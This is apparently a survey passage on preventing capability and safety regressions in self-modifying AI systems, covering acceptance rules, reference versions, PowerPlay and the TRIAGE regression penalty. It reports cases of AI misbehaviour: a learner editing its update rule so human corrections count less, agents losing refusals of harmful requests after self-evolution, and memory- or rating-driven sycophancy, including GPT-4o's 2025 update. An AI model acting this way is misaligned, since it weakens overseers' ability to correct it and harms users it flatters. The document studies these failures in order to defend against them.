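A learning guarantee is distribution-free if some number of examples is enough to bring the learner close to the best predictor in the family, with high probability, whatever process generates the data. In their main theorem, Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying system keeps such a guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of everything it could reach through changes it would accept. A revised version of the paper clarifies that the limit must apply to all the reachable families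 together. A family with only one predictor has zero capacity, but an endless series of such families can together fit any set of labels.

They also propose an acceptance rule with two gates. A candidate must pass both:

- **Validation:** its error on a separate validation set must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** its family must lie within a reference family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K(m), a limit that depends on the number of training examples.

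The term ε is a margin for chance. The designer chooses it so that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the reference family is within ε of its true error. The margin appears twice because the candidate's true error may be ε higher than measured and the current version's may be ε lower. Each accepted change therefore reduces the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 0.40, the best predictor in the reference family has an error of 0.20, and τ is 0.01, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

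The rule is strict. The margin ε grows roughly as √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where K is the capacity limit, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the unknown constant in front is 1, then K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 give an ε of about 0.10. A candidate would then have to reduce the error by more than 20 percentage points, so a system with a 15% error could never accept another change.

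In one of the paper's numerical experiments, the two-gate rule accepted a few early changes to the family and then stopped. Policies without a capacity limit kept expanding it, and their predictions on new data got worse. Test loss, which measures that error, was 0.409 without the limit and 0.350 with it, about 14% lower. The paper's figure of 17% comes from dividing the difference by the smaller loss. Another experiment fixed the family and let the system change its training procedure. Limiting the total size of the training steps kept the gap between training and test loss small, while unlimited training produced a larger gap that persisted. Both experiments compare the rule with policies that never stop, so they are stronger evidence that unlimited growth is harmful than that the capacity gate itself helps.

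The result has limited application to current agents. The known capacity bound for a standard neural network grows slightly faster than the number of weights, and a large language model has many billions of weights. No realistic validation set is big enough to make the formal margin informative for such models, yet they often learn well. The revised paper acknowledges that a system exceeding the limit loses a worst-case guarantee but may still be able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest using the number of parameters, the size of a retrieval system's document collection, or the number of functions in an agent's tool library as practical stand-ins for capacity. These are easy to track, but nobody has established how closely they correspond to an agent's ability to learn.

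The two gates also do not protect old tasks, because the validation gate uses average error. A system that needs both kinds of protection needs a regression penalty in addition to the gates.

The same researchers later examined a more specific loss, that of the ability to learn from correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and repeatedly edits its own update rule so that corrections count for less. Its task scores can keep rising while the same amount of correction changes it less and less. This position paper does not claim to have shown the effect in deployed systems, but it suggests a test that fits easily into a protected set. The designer gives copies of the current version and the candidate the same batch of corrections, then checks each on related cases outside the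 batch. If the current version applies the lesson to those cases and the candidate doesn't, the candidate has become worse at learning from correction, which ordinary task scores would not show.

### Safe behaviour

Refusing a harmful request rarely helps a system complete a task, so a score based on completed tasks does not reward the system for continuing to refuse. Shao and colleagues tested whether self-modifying agents lose such behaviour without anyone attacking them. They use the term misevolution for self-modification that has unintended, harmful results.

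Their clearest measurement comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past work into strategies and consults them later. They ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it practise for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Then they gave it requests for harmful code from a test called RedCode-Gen:

| | Before practice, no memory | After practice, with memory |
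|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points but successful attacks rose by only 20, so more than half of the requests that the agent no longer refused did not end in a successful attack. The comparison alone can't show whether the advice in the strategies caused the loss or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect, but the loss matters to a designer either way. The model's weights were the same before and after, so a safety test of the model without its memory would have found no change.

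Training can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model they tested was less safe after this training. When they repeated the training themselves and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. This suggests that comparing each step only with the one before could miss a large total loss. SEAgent, a computer-operating agent unrelated to the similarly named SE-Agent, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training itself, but afterwards did neither reliably.

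A memory of past successes can also lead an agent to please people in ways that hurt their interests. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one, an agent whose reassuring answers had earned good feedback told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had scored well in the past over the interests of the user or the business. The researchers designed the cases to expose this problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would arise in normal use.

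The paper also reports that agents created or reused tools with potential security flaws in more than 76% of cases and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These are serious faults, but they are regressions only if an earlier version did better. A protected set can only preserve caution that a system already has.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests whether agents still behave safely when their memory mixes correct information with misleading entries from eight categories of risk. In one example, a user remarks that caffeine relieves headaches and confirms it straight away, so a medical assistant stores the remark.

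A designer who adds such tests should run them on the complete system, including its accumulated memory, prompts and tools. The tests should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a candidate that refuses everything would show no loss of safe behaviour.

### Two releases that passed their tests

People, not the products themselves, made the changes in the two cases below. But the staff who approved the changes had to judge whether a new version had lost something that mattered, which is also what an acceptance rule is meant to check. They had several layers of tests, as well as colleagues who used the products, and still missed losses that users later noticed.

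**Claude Code, March and April 2026.** Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes to the harness, not to the models' weights.

The best known was a prompt edit. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Opus 4.7, wrote at length, so staff added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. They tested it for several weeks, found no regressions, and released it on 16 April. After complaints, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

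Even a broad suite can hide a drop of that size in its average. The team had a clue about where to look. Anthropic says that the model's long answers made it better at hard problems, so an instruction to write less was most likely to do harm on those problems. When a designer knows what the edited part was doing for the system, tests of that function belong in the protected set for the change, alongside a broad suite to catch unpredicted effects. Anthropic now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to the system prompt.

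Another change exposed a gap in the test conditions. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the system clear it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Adding more coding problems to the tests would not have caught it if each problem started in a fresh session.

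Anthropic knew that the remaining change would make results worse and chose to allow it. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the high setting sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users disagreed with this tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had measured the right thing, but staff gave too little weight to the loss. They might have weighed it differently if they had asked users first.

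The complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times, and the combined effect resembled ordinary variation in feedback. In an outside audit reported by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but a program can check in every session whether an agent reads files before editing them, even when nobody knows the right answer to the task.

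OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Tests of the model before release and A/B tests had generally looked good. A/B tests give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the positive results.

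The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting this problem because they relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on those same ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a test based on their ratings then records an improvement. A protected set needs some measurements that don't share the biases of the score used to guide the change. This matters even more for a self-modifying system, which may optimise against its score for many rounds.

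OpenAI also thinks that several changes that each seemed beneficial alone may together have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately can't rule out a combined effect like this, so the protected set has to run on the combined version too.

OpenAI could easily have foreseen the need for a sycophancy test. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Comparing the Model Spec's rules with the list of release tests would have shown that this test was missing.

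Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated results overrule the expert testers. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. Under this policy, a vague sense that something is wrong could block many harmless updates, and some of the testers in April were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. Developers could instead turn that unease into a specific test and run it on both versions before deciding.

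## Choosing the earlier version to compare with

To count a loss, a designer has to decide how well the system did before, and "before" can mean several things. Let s be the candidate's score on a capability, such as the percentage of its tests that the candidate passes, and let b be the reference score, the level the candidate has to keep. The loss on that capability, in percentage points, is

max(0, b − s).

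A candidate that scores 66 against a reference of 70 has lost 4 points, and one that scores 75 has lost nothing.

The choice of b can change the result. Suppose a system has had four versions, each tested on code, mathematics and customer service. Version 1 scored 70, 60 and 50; version 2 scored 60, 80 and 55; version 3 scored 80, 70 and 60; and version 4, the current one, scores 85, 65 and 57. A candidate scores 84, 66 and 58.

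| Reference | Code | Mathematics | Customer service | Candidate's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate predecessor (version 4) | 85 | 65 | 57 | 1 |
| Best version so far, by average (version 3) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 6 |
| Original version (version 1) | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Best score ever reached on each capability | 85 | 80 | 60 | 17 |
| Equal average of all four versions | 73.75 | 68.75 | 55.5 | 2.75 |

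The 17 points come from comparing the candidate with a combination of records that no single version has achieved. Version 4 set the record for code, version 2 for mathematics and version 3 for customer service. One version might be able to match all three, but this may not be possible if the capabilities compete for something limited, such as space in a skill library.

### How small losses add up

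Comparing with the immediate predecessor takes the least extra testing, because the system has usually just tested it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an eight-day run produced 99 proposed rewrites of an agent. The system accepted seven, and the grade of the current version rose from 0.703 to 0.778. When every accepted version has to beat the one before it, the immediate predecessor also has the best grade so far. The choice of reference matters when a rule tolerates small losses, or when some capabilities decline while the average rises.

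Some tolerance is hard to avoid because scores vary by chance. But suppose a rule lets each version lose 5% of what its predecessor could do. If ten versions in a row lose the full 5% and regain nothing, the last one keeps 0.95^10 = 0.599 of the original ability, a loss of about 40%. After 14 versions, more than half is gone, even though no comparison between consecutive versions shows a loss of more than 5%.

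The next table applies the same 5% tolerance to different reference versions. The middle column starts from a score of 100 and assumes that every version loses as much as the tolerance allows. The last column assumes that the system has just improved from 60 to 80.

| Reference | Score after ten versions of steady loss | Lowest score allowed after a rise from 60 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate predecessor | 60 | 76 |
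| Original version | 95 | 57 |
| Best score so far | 95 | 76 |
| Equal average of all earlier versions | 86 | 66.5 |

Requiring each new version to perform at least as well as the original prevents small losses from adding up until the system falls below its starting level. However, the system could lose everything it has learned since the start and still pass.

Medical statisticians knew about slow loss, which they call bio-creep, before self-modifying agents existed. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one, a series of approvals can end with a drug considerably worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They scored each model on sensitivity (the share of sick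 patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures took turns. Each step looked like a reasonable trade, but every pair of steps left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The final specificity, averaged over 50 runs, was:

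| Reference | Gradual decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Last approved model | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Initial model only | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every previously approved model | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Only the comparison with every approved model did well in both simulations. That policy also limited the errors that build up over repeated statistical tests, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole difference. The last approved model worked well as a reference in the second simulation, where large declines were easy to spot, but failed when each decline was small enough to fit within the tolerance.

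The stricter policy can delay good updates. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose every proposal was a large improvement, and all the policies that allowed updates finished at about 80% specificity. But the policy that compared each proposal with every approved model took longer to accept them, so its average specificity over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% for the policy that used only the last approved model.

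For agent harnesses, *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the best total score so far, S\*, as the reference, so the reference never falls. A candidate must score at least S\* − δ, where δ is the difference found between repeated tests of an unchanged harness. On the paper's coding benchmark, with 89 tasks and two attempts at each, δ was three passes out of 178, or 1.7 points.

The floor matters because their rule sometimes accepts a candidate that scores slightly lower, for example because it costs less to run. If the rule instead allowed a drop of 1.7 points from the immediate predecessor, the score could fall by 34 points over 20 rounds. With the floor, the measured score can never be more than 1.7 points below its best. However, S\* is a total, so a gain in one capability can offset the loss of another. The experiments also don't show how much the floor contributed, because Xia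 and colleagues removed it only together with their other acceptance conditions. Removing them all lowered the average score on three unfamiliar benchmarks from 43.6 to 41.0.

An average over earlier versions falls more slowly than the predecessor's score. In the example of steady loss, a rule based on the equally weighted average permits a total loss of 14% after ten versions and 23% after 100. A rule based on the predecessor would permit almost total loss after 100 versions. The average also rises slowly, so it only partly protects recent gains.

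Yu and colleagues, whose work on capability erosion came up earlier, use a different kind of average. They combine the losses on all earlier sets of tasks:

L_old(R) = Σ α_i L_i(R), with the weights α_i adding up to 1.

R is a version of the system, and L_i(R) is its average loss (a measure of error) on the tasks from stage i. Erosion occurs when L_old is higher for the new version than for the one just before it. The weights determine how much each old set of tasks counts, but each new version is still compared with its immediate predecessor, so this definition does not by itself prevent a gradual loss of capability.

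### Why the best score is usually too high

The highest score among earlier versions is partly luck. Suppose a system's true success rate on some capability stays at 60% through ten versions, and the designer measures each version on 50 fresh tests. The number of passes will vary around 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the highest of the ten readings will average about 35.2 passes, or 70.5%. A designer who uses that reading as the reference requires a success rate that no version ever had. The gap grows with the number of versions. After 100 versions, the highest reading would average about 77%, even if the true rate were still 60%.

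Such a record can block nearly all further change. If the record is 35 passes out of 50, an exact copy of the system has about a 10% chance of matching it. A candidate whose true pass rate has improved to 65% has about a 28% chance. With a separate record for each of ten capabilities, the exact copy would almost never match all ten.

Larger test sets help. With 500 tests per version, the highest of ten readings averages about 63%. Another remedy, which takes fewer tests, is to run the record holder again on new tests and use only the new result as b. Luck in the first result affects which version is re-tested but not the second result, which will average 60% in this example.

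The medical simulations show that a demanding reference can work if the old versions can still run. Requiring a new model to be at most 5 points worse than every approved model on every measure amounts to a best-ever reference with a 5-point tolerance. But Feng and colleagues did not use a stored record of past results for this comparison. They ran both the old and new models on data collected after the manufacturer proposed the update.

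### PowerPlay

A designer who allows no losses does not need to choose which earlier version to compare with. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system built on this principle. The system starts with a simple problem solver and makes it more general by having it invent its own tasks. If every version can solve all the tasks so far, the immediate predecessor already matches the best earlier result on each task, so comparing a new version with either one sets the same requirement.

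Most learning systems receive a task and search for a way to solve it. PowerPlay searches for a task and a change to the solver at the same time. In round i, it tries out many small programs, each with a limited amount of time to do three jobs:

- **Invent a task.** The program produces a description of a new task, T_i, including a way to check the answer and, if it wishes, limits on the solver's running time and size.
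- **Modify the solver.** It changes the current solver, s_(i−1), to produce a candidate, s_i.
- **Demonstrate that the change is correct.** It shows that s_(i−1) cannot solve T_i, and that s_i can solve T_i and every earlier task, T_1 to T_(i−1).

Once the first program finishes all three jobs, its task joins the list permanently and its candidate becomes the current solver. Because the tasks can include limits on time and size, a new task may be to solve an old one faster or with a smaller solver.

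Searching for a task and a solver together need not be harder than searching for a solver alone. There are far more pairs to search, but the system can choose an easy task. The search also favours changes that are quick to check, because the time spent on the demonstration counts towards the program's limit.

Checking can easily become the most expensive part. With one new task per round and a full recheck each time, the successful candidates in the first 1,000 rounds need 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tests between them, and the failed candidates need more. Schmidhuber suggests several ways to reduce the cost:

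The most general method is to prove mathematically that the new solver can still do the old tasks, without running them. The Gödel machine uses this method, but current agents cannot produce such proofs.

A more practical way is to record which parts of the solver each task uses. If a change affects a part that only 30 of 1,000 tasks use, the system needs to recheck only those 30. The search then tends to find changes that affect few tasks, because those are quicker to check.

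The system can also freeze every part that an old task uses and allow only additions. If the old tasks never run the new parts, the additions can't break them, so the old tasks don't need rechecking. In the simplest form of this design, each task number starts a separate subprogram. This makes forgetting impossible, but a new task doesn't automatically benefit from existing solutions.

These savings carry over only partly to language-model agents. An agent reads its system prompt on every task, so a change there requires a full recheck. A stored procedure for refunds applies to fewer tasks, but a record of past runs can't rule out over-triggering, where the agent applies a new procedure to tasks that never needed it.

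### What the first experiments found

*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the idea on two small neural networks. The first network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. For each new task, the search picked a point and required the opposite of the network's current label, then trained the network until it labelled that point and all earlier ones correctly. The search spent about half its time simplifying the network. At first a straight line could separate the two labels. As more points were added, the boundary had to bend to fit them without mislabelling the earlier ones.

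The second network had 1,120 connections and controlled a small window that moved across a photograph of the city of Lugano. A task consisted of a set of input numbers and an internal state that the network had to reach before it stopped. For each new task, the search changed a few connection weights at random and kept the result only if the network solved the new task and still reached the saved state for every earlier one.

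In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system completed 340 tasks of its own. Of these, 67 were new skills and 273 simplified the network or reduced the number of connections it used. The search changed between 1 and 15 weights at a time. The changes that produced a new skill altered only 2.9 weights on average, although a typical task used about 600 connections. Small changes were more likely to survive because they disturbed fewer old skills and took less time to check.

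This is good evidence that a system can keep learning for a while under a rule that allows no losses. It is weaker evidence that the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because the experiments had no comparison system that was allowed to forget. They also included no tasks from outside the system. A task such as moving a window until a network reaches some internal state is easy to check but has no obvious use. A system that can pick its own tasks can also avoid the ones that conflict with what it has already learned, which an agent can't do if it has to take the tasks its users bring.

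### What "cannot forget" covers

Schmidhuber writes that PowerPlay cannot forget skills it has learned. This is true of the strict version by construction, but only for the tasks on the list and under the conditions recorded there.

A task can be added to the list only if the previous solver could not do it. The list therefore omits anything the solver can already do, either from the start or because an old skill happens to carry over, and a later change may destroy those abilities without breaking the rule. This hardly matters for a small network that starts with almost no abilities, but it would leave out most of what an agent built on a large language model can do. A designer who borrows the method should start the list with tasks that the original version already solves.

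The guarantee also requires old tasks to be repeatable. If the outside world changes, PowerPlay can't put the solver back in the original situation, so it replays the recorded inputs and checks that the solver responds with the same actions. Replaying often takes less work than a new attempt, but a solver that has found a better route to the same goal would fail the check. Passing the check also doesn't show that the old actions still work. Schmidhuber treats the same goal in a changed environment as a different task, even if the only change is noise in the inputs.

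Efficiency has less protection. In the window experiment, some old skills temporarily used more connections, but dozens of others used fewer, which offset the increase. A designer who cares how efficiently a particular task is solved has to set a limit in the task's description.

Schmidhuber expects that the system will find it harder and harder to invent new tasks without forgetting old solutions, and proposes softer versions of the rule. One accepts a change if it reduces the total resources needed to solve all the tasks so far, including time and solver size, by a minimum amount. The system can then give up an old skill if doing so reduces resource use enough elsewhere, a weakness shared by any rule based on an average. Another version accepts a change if the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below a set limit. Small risks still add up over many changes, as small losses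 do. If each change has an independent 1% chance of losing an earlier solution, the chance of at least one loss over 100 changes is 63%.

### Which reference to use, and when to re-test it

For most self-modifying systems, the immediate predecessor is the right reference for every candidate. The comparison takes little compute, and if it shows a loss, the latest change is the likely cause. The system also needs a second reference that isn't updated with each accepted change, to catch losses that are too small to detect individually but accumulate over many changes.

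The original version is a good baseline when people already relied on it and any later gains are a bonus. When the gains matter as much because users now depend on them, a stored copy of the best version is better, provided the designer has confirmed its score on fresh tests. Averaging the scores of several versions makes sense when each score comes from only a few tests, because random errors partly cancel out. The best past score on each capability is more useful as a warning than as a condition for accepting a new version. If the current score is far below it, the designer has good reason to retest the version that achieved it and, if the gap persists, can look for what the system lost.

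How often to make the second comparison depends on how much loss each step allows. If every accepted version may lose a fraction d of its predecessor's ability, and the designer wants the total loss to stay within D, the number of accepted changes between comparisons should be no more than

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − d).

With d = 5% and D = 10%, n is about 2, so the system needs a comparison with the fixed reference after every two accepted changes, or after every ten if d = 1%. Rejected candidates don't count because they don't change the system. The run that tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven would have needed only seven extra comparisons to check every accepted version against the original.

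The designer should also rerun the old version whenever the tests, the tools, the grader or the mix of requests changes, because its stored score was measured under the old conditions. Xia and colleagues always test a harness and its baseline in the same period, with the same tools and grader. Rerunning old versions can't solve every such problem. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the models' ranking kept changing over time. Even the policy that checked every approved model accepted updates that only looked better for a while, and its average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier statistical safeguards against bio-creep work only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

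Comparing a new version with every earlier one takes more work as the list grows. Feng and colleagues reduce the work by starting with the oldest version and stopping at the first failure. They acknowledge that the two policies they designed to limit errors can't do so indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A self-modifying agent can go through more versions in a week than a medical device does in a couple of years, so the timing of its reviews should depend on the number of accepted changes rather than on elapsed time.

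## Turning lost capabilities into a penalty

Measuring a loss of capability has no effect until a rule attaches a consequence to it. The consequence can be as mild as a sentence asking the system to be careful, or as severe as rejecting every candidate that fails a test its predecessor passed. Most working systems fall in between, and small differences in their formulas can decide which candidates they accept.

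### Asking the system to avoid regressions

Qu and colleagues used the mildest form, an instruction, in their RSI-Env experiments. They told the system to improve "while avoiding regressions in its existing capabilities" when they left the direction of improvement open, and to preserve its other capabilities when they set a broad goal such as reasoning or knowledge. In the knowledge run described earlier, the system was given the second instruction and still lost 12 points on GPQA Diamond.

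Losses were common in the other runs too. The system modified itself in four runs, and a stronger outside model modified it in eight. All twelve final systems scored lower than the starting system on at least one of four benchmarks, and 25 of the 48 final scores were lower than at the start. Some of these drops amount to one task out of 89 and could easily be chance, but three of the GPQA Diamond scores fell by more than 8 points, or about 17 questions.

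A system can follow such an instruction only if it can tell what it is breaking. In these runs it had no benchmark results, so it had to write its own tests. In another run, the goal was SimpleQA itself and the system could ask for its score, but accuracy still fell from 82.0% to 65.6%. As in the knowledge run, the acceptance rule allowed a worse version to replace a better one. Every run included some form of the instruction, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it helped.

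Zhang and colleagues give a measured loss slightly more influence by using it to decide what the system should repair next. They check the system against a list of criteria and give each one a priority:

priority = (1 − o) + max(0, o_prev − o)

Here o is the share of graded runs in which the current version meets the criterion, and o_prev is the same share for the previous version. With one run per criterion, a criterion that the system has just stopped meeting gets a priority of 2, and any criterion that didn't regress gets at most 1. With three runs, a fall from three successes to two gives a priority of only 2/3, so a criterion that the system never meets ranks higher, as Zhang and colleagues intend. The priority directs the next edit towards regressed criteria, but it can't stop an edit that causes a regression from being accepted.

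### A general formula

Rules that do affect acceptance have a common structure. The formula below is a summary of the family, and no single paper uses it in exactly this form:

J = S − λ × Σ aᵢ × max(0, bᵢ − sᵢ − tᵢ)

S is the candidate's overall score. For each protected item i, sᵢ is the candidate's score, bᵢ is the reference score, tᵢ is a tolerance for small drops, and aᵢ is the item's weight. The penalty weight λ converts the total loss into the units of S. If the reference is the current version, its own penalty is zero, so the rule accepts the candidate when J is higher than the current version's overall score.

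The max(0, …) makes this a regression penalty. Without it, a gain on one item would cancel a loss on another, and the formula would be a weighted average again. The tolerance is subtracted from each item's loss separately, so if the protected items are ten skills, each with a tolerance of 5 points, a candidate can lose 5 points on all ten without any penalty. A designer can prevent this by subtracting one tolerance from the total loss instead.

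When every item is a pass-or-fail test and the tolerance is zero, setting aᵢ = 1 makes the sum equal to the number of losses, ℓ. Setting aᵢ = 1/n, where n is the number of tests the current version passes, makes it equal to the regression rate, ρ.

A cap rejects any candidate whose losses exceed a limit, rather than subtracting a penalty from its score. A ban is a cap of zero, and a subtracted penalty approaches a ban as λ grows. Xia and colleagues' floor is also a hard limit, but it applies only to the total score. They call it non-compensatory because a candidate below the floor can't make up the shortfall by costing less to run.

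### TRIAGE

Yang and colleagues used a subtracted penalty in TRIAGE, the system behind their comparison of evolved harnesses across eight programming languages and three models. In each of the 24 combinations, a model repairs real software bugs and edits its own harness. The model gets three rounds of editing and 20 practice tasks, which the paper calls the evolution split. Another 50 tasks stay hidden until the end.

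After each round, TRIAGE calculates a selection score:

selection score = s − λρ, with λ = 2

Here s is the share of practice tasks that the new version solves. The regression rate ρ is the share of tasks solved by the best version so far that the new version fails. The choice of λ depends on both being fractions between 0 and 1. If s were a percentage, a regression rate of 0.2 would subtract only 0.4 of a percentage point and would hardly ever change a decision.

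TRIAGE allows the next round to start from a version whose score has dropped by up to 0.12, a little over two tasks in 20, so that the system has a chance to repair the damage from a promising edit. It keeps the best version in reserve and returns to it after two rounds without improvement, or immediately after a drop of 0.25. At the end, it delivers the version with the best score, or the original harness if that did better on the practice tasks.

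Before the next round tests an edit, the model must also write a contract for it. This structured record lists the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the proposed fix, the tasks that should now pass, and the tasks that the edit puts at risk. After the round, TRIAGE compares these predictions with the results and separates the regressions the model predicted from those it did not. A predicted regression still counts in ρ, but the prediction helps whoever has to find the cause.

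For example, in the run that combined C++ with Claude Haiku 4.5, the original harness solved 10% of the practice tasks. In 16 of the 18 failures, the model had edited the project's test files as well as the faulty code. Those edits conflicted with the grader's own changes to the same files, so the grader gave a score of zero to fixes that were often correct. The change proposed in the first contract was to tell the model never to modify test files. The contract listed 16 tasks that should pass and two at risk, probably the only two that the original harness had solved.

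The score rose to 62.5%, with no unpredicted regressions. The follow-up record lists one predicted fix as confirmed and four as missed. These counts are hard to reconcile with the score, because a rise that large required at least eight of the 16 named tasks to improve. The record may cover only some of the tasks or use a stricter definition of success. In the second round, the model added a reminder to build the project and run the failing test before submitting, and the score reached 72.5%. The third edit extended the rule about test files to some related files. The score stayed at 72.5%, so TRIAGE kept the second version.

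On the hidden tasks, this harness solved 87.1%, compared with 12.9% for the original. The results for all 24 combinations, as percentages of hidden tasks solved before and after, were:

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9 → 87.1 | 34.3 → 65.7 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| Java | 2.9 → 82.9 | 24.3 → 54.3 | 22.9 → 28.6 |
| C | 30.0 → 81.7 | 38.3 → 65.0 | 28.3 → 36.7 |
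| JavaScript | 31.5 → 75.9 | 38.9 → 59.3 | 33.3 → 31.5 |
| TypeScript | 34.6 → 86.5 | 44.2 → 63.5 | 46.2 → 44.2 |
| Rust | 11.1 → 72.2 | 18.5 → 35.2 | 24.1 → 20.4 |
| Go | 13.0 → 37.0 | 18.5 → 33.3 | 22.2 → 22.2 |
| Python | 75.0 → 73.2 | 73.2 → 66.1 | 67.9 → 67.9 |

Returning the original harness when nothing beats it keeps the gain from falling below zero only on the practice tasks. Yang and colleagues write that it does so for the reported gain, but five of the 24 scores on the hidden tasks fell. Most of these falls are too small to mean much. The largest, 7.1 points for DeepSeek on Python, just passes the paper's most lenient significance test, but one such fall among 24 comparisons could easily be chance.

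The large gains are good evidence that TRIAGE works as a whole, but readers can learn little from them about its penalty, because Yang and colleagues did not test the system without it. They also did not test the system without the contracts, and they ran each combination only once. They report that the new harnesses recovered 256 hidden tasks but not how many were lost, so readers can't tell how well the penalty protected old abilities beyond the 20 practice tasks.

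### How many gains pay for one loss

The earlier example had 100 tests, of which the current version passed 60. The candidate gained 15 and lost 12. The rules disagree about it:

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.63 against 0.60 | Accept |
| w − 2ℓ | 15 − 24 = −9 | Reject |
| TRIAGE's selection score | 0.63 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.23 against 0.60 | Reject |

Wang and colleagues define the net gain as w − λℓ and require it to be positive, with λ at least 1. Both penalties in the table use λ = 2, but the same value has a different effect in each. With w − λℓ, the candidate fails once λ exceeds 1.25. With TRIAGE's formula, it fails once λ exceeds 0.15, because the penalty for a regression rate of 0.20 is then larger than the 0.03 gain in the score.

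To compare the two formulas, a designer can work out how many wins each one demands for a loss. Let N be the number of tests. The candidate's score differs from the current version's by (w − ℓ)/N, and its regression rate is ℓ/n. TRIAGE's formula therefore prefers the candidate when

(w − ℓ)/N > 2ℓ/n,

which rearranges to

w > ℓ(1 + 2N/n).

The other formula requires w > λℓ, whatever the values of N and n. With λ = 2 in both, the number of wins must exceed the following multiple of the losses:

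| Tests the current version passes | TRIAGE's formula | w − 2ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 2 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 2 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2 |

In the 100-test example, 12 losses would require more than 52 wins under TRIAGE's formula. Only 40 tests are available to win, so no candidate with 12 losses could pass.

On a small test set, the penalty can rule out any loss at all. With 20 tasks, an edit that loses even one is always rejected under TRIAGE's formula if the current version solves one or two tasks, or 17 or more, because even solving every remaining task would not offset the penalty. The C++ run started in this range, with an original harness that solved two tasks. If the first edit had broken one of them, ρ would have been 0.5 and the selection score 0.625 − 1.0 = −0.375. The edit would have ranked below the original even though it raised the score from 10% to 62.5%.

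On a small task set, the formula w − 2ℓ also amounts to a ban on losses, but only when fewer than three tasks remain unsolved. It may be too lenient when the current version solves few tasks. If that version solves two, a candidate can lose one of them, half of what the system could do, in return for three new ones. A designer may well want that trade at such an early stage, since the system has little to protect.

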